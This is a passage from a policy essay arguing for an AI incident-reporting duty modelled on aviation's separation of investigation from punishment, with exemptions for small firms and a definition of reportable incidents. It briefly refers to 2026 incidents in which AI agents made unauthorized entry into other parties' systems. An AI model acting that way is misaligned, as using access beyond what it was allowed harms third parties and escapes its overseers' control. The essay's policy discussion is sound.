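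Getting companies to report candidly is the harder problem. A useful report explains what failed, what engineers knew and when they knew it. Hoefer warns that the same information would be very useful to a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor. The National Law Review article on the October guidance advises companies to consider running investigations under a lawyer's direction to preserve legal protections. That advice is sensible for a company, but following it tends to make reports less frank.

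Who receives the reports could make this worse. Michael is designing the reporting system and works for the Defense Department, which Anthropic is fighting in court over its supply-chain designation. Ferguson helps lead the same task force while his agency investigates Anthropic and OpenAI. An Anthropic engineer writing a frank account of a failure might reasonably wonder which of these officials will use it and for what purpose.

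American aviation separates investigation from punishment. Airlines must notify the National Transportation Safety Board immediately after an accident, and the board investigates causes but does not punish anyone. Pilots can also report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA. If they do so within 10 days, the Federal Aviation Administration will usually waive penalties for an unintentional violation, but not for accidents or crimes. A similar system for AI could bar regulators from using a prompt report as evidence against the company that sent it, but still let them subpoena the underlying logs. Victims would keep their right to sue.

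Cost is a stronger objection to a reporting duty for small companies and nonprofit evaluators than for the largest developers, which already employ lawyers and security teams. Congress could exempt small companies and nonprofit evaluators unless they train or test the most capable models.

A narrow duty can also cover the wrong incidents. California's is limited mostly to deaths, injuries and enormous losses, so it would probably have missed all three incidents of 2026. A better duty would define a reportable incident by what the model or the thief did. Developers could have to report any unauthorized entry by their agents into someone else's system, and any unauthorized copying of model weights, whether or not anyone was hurt. The requirement to report unauthorized entry would have covered all three incidents. OpenAI's review had led it to notify dozens of third parties by late September,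 so the number of reports might be manageable even in a year with many incidents.
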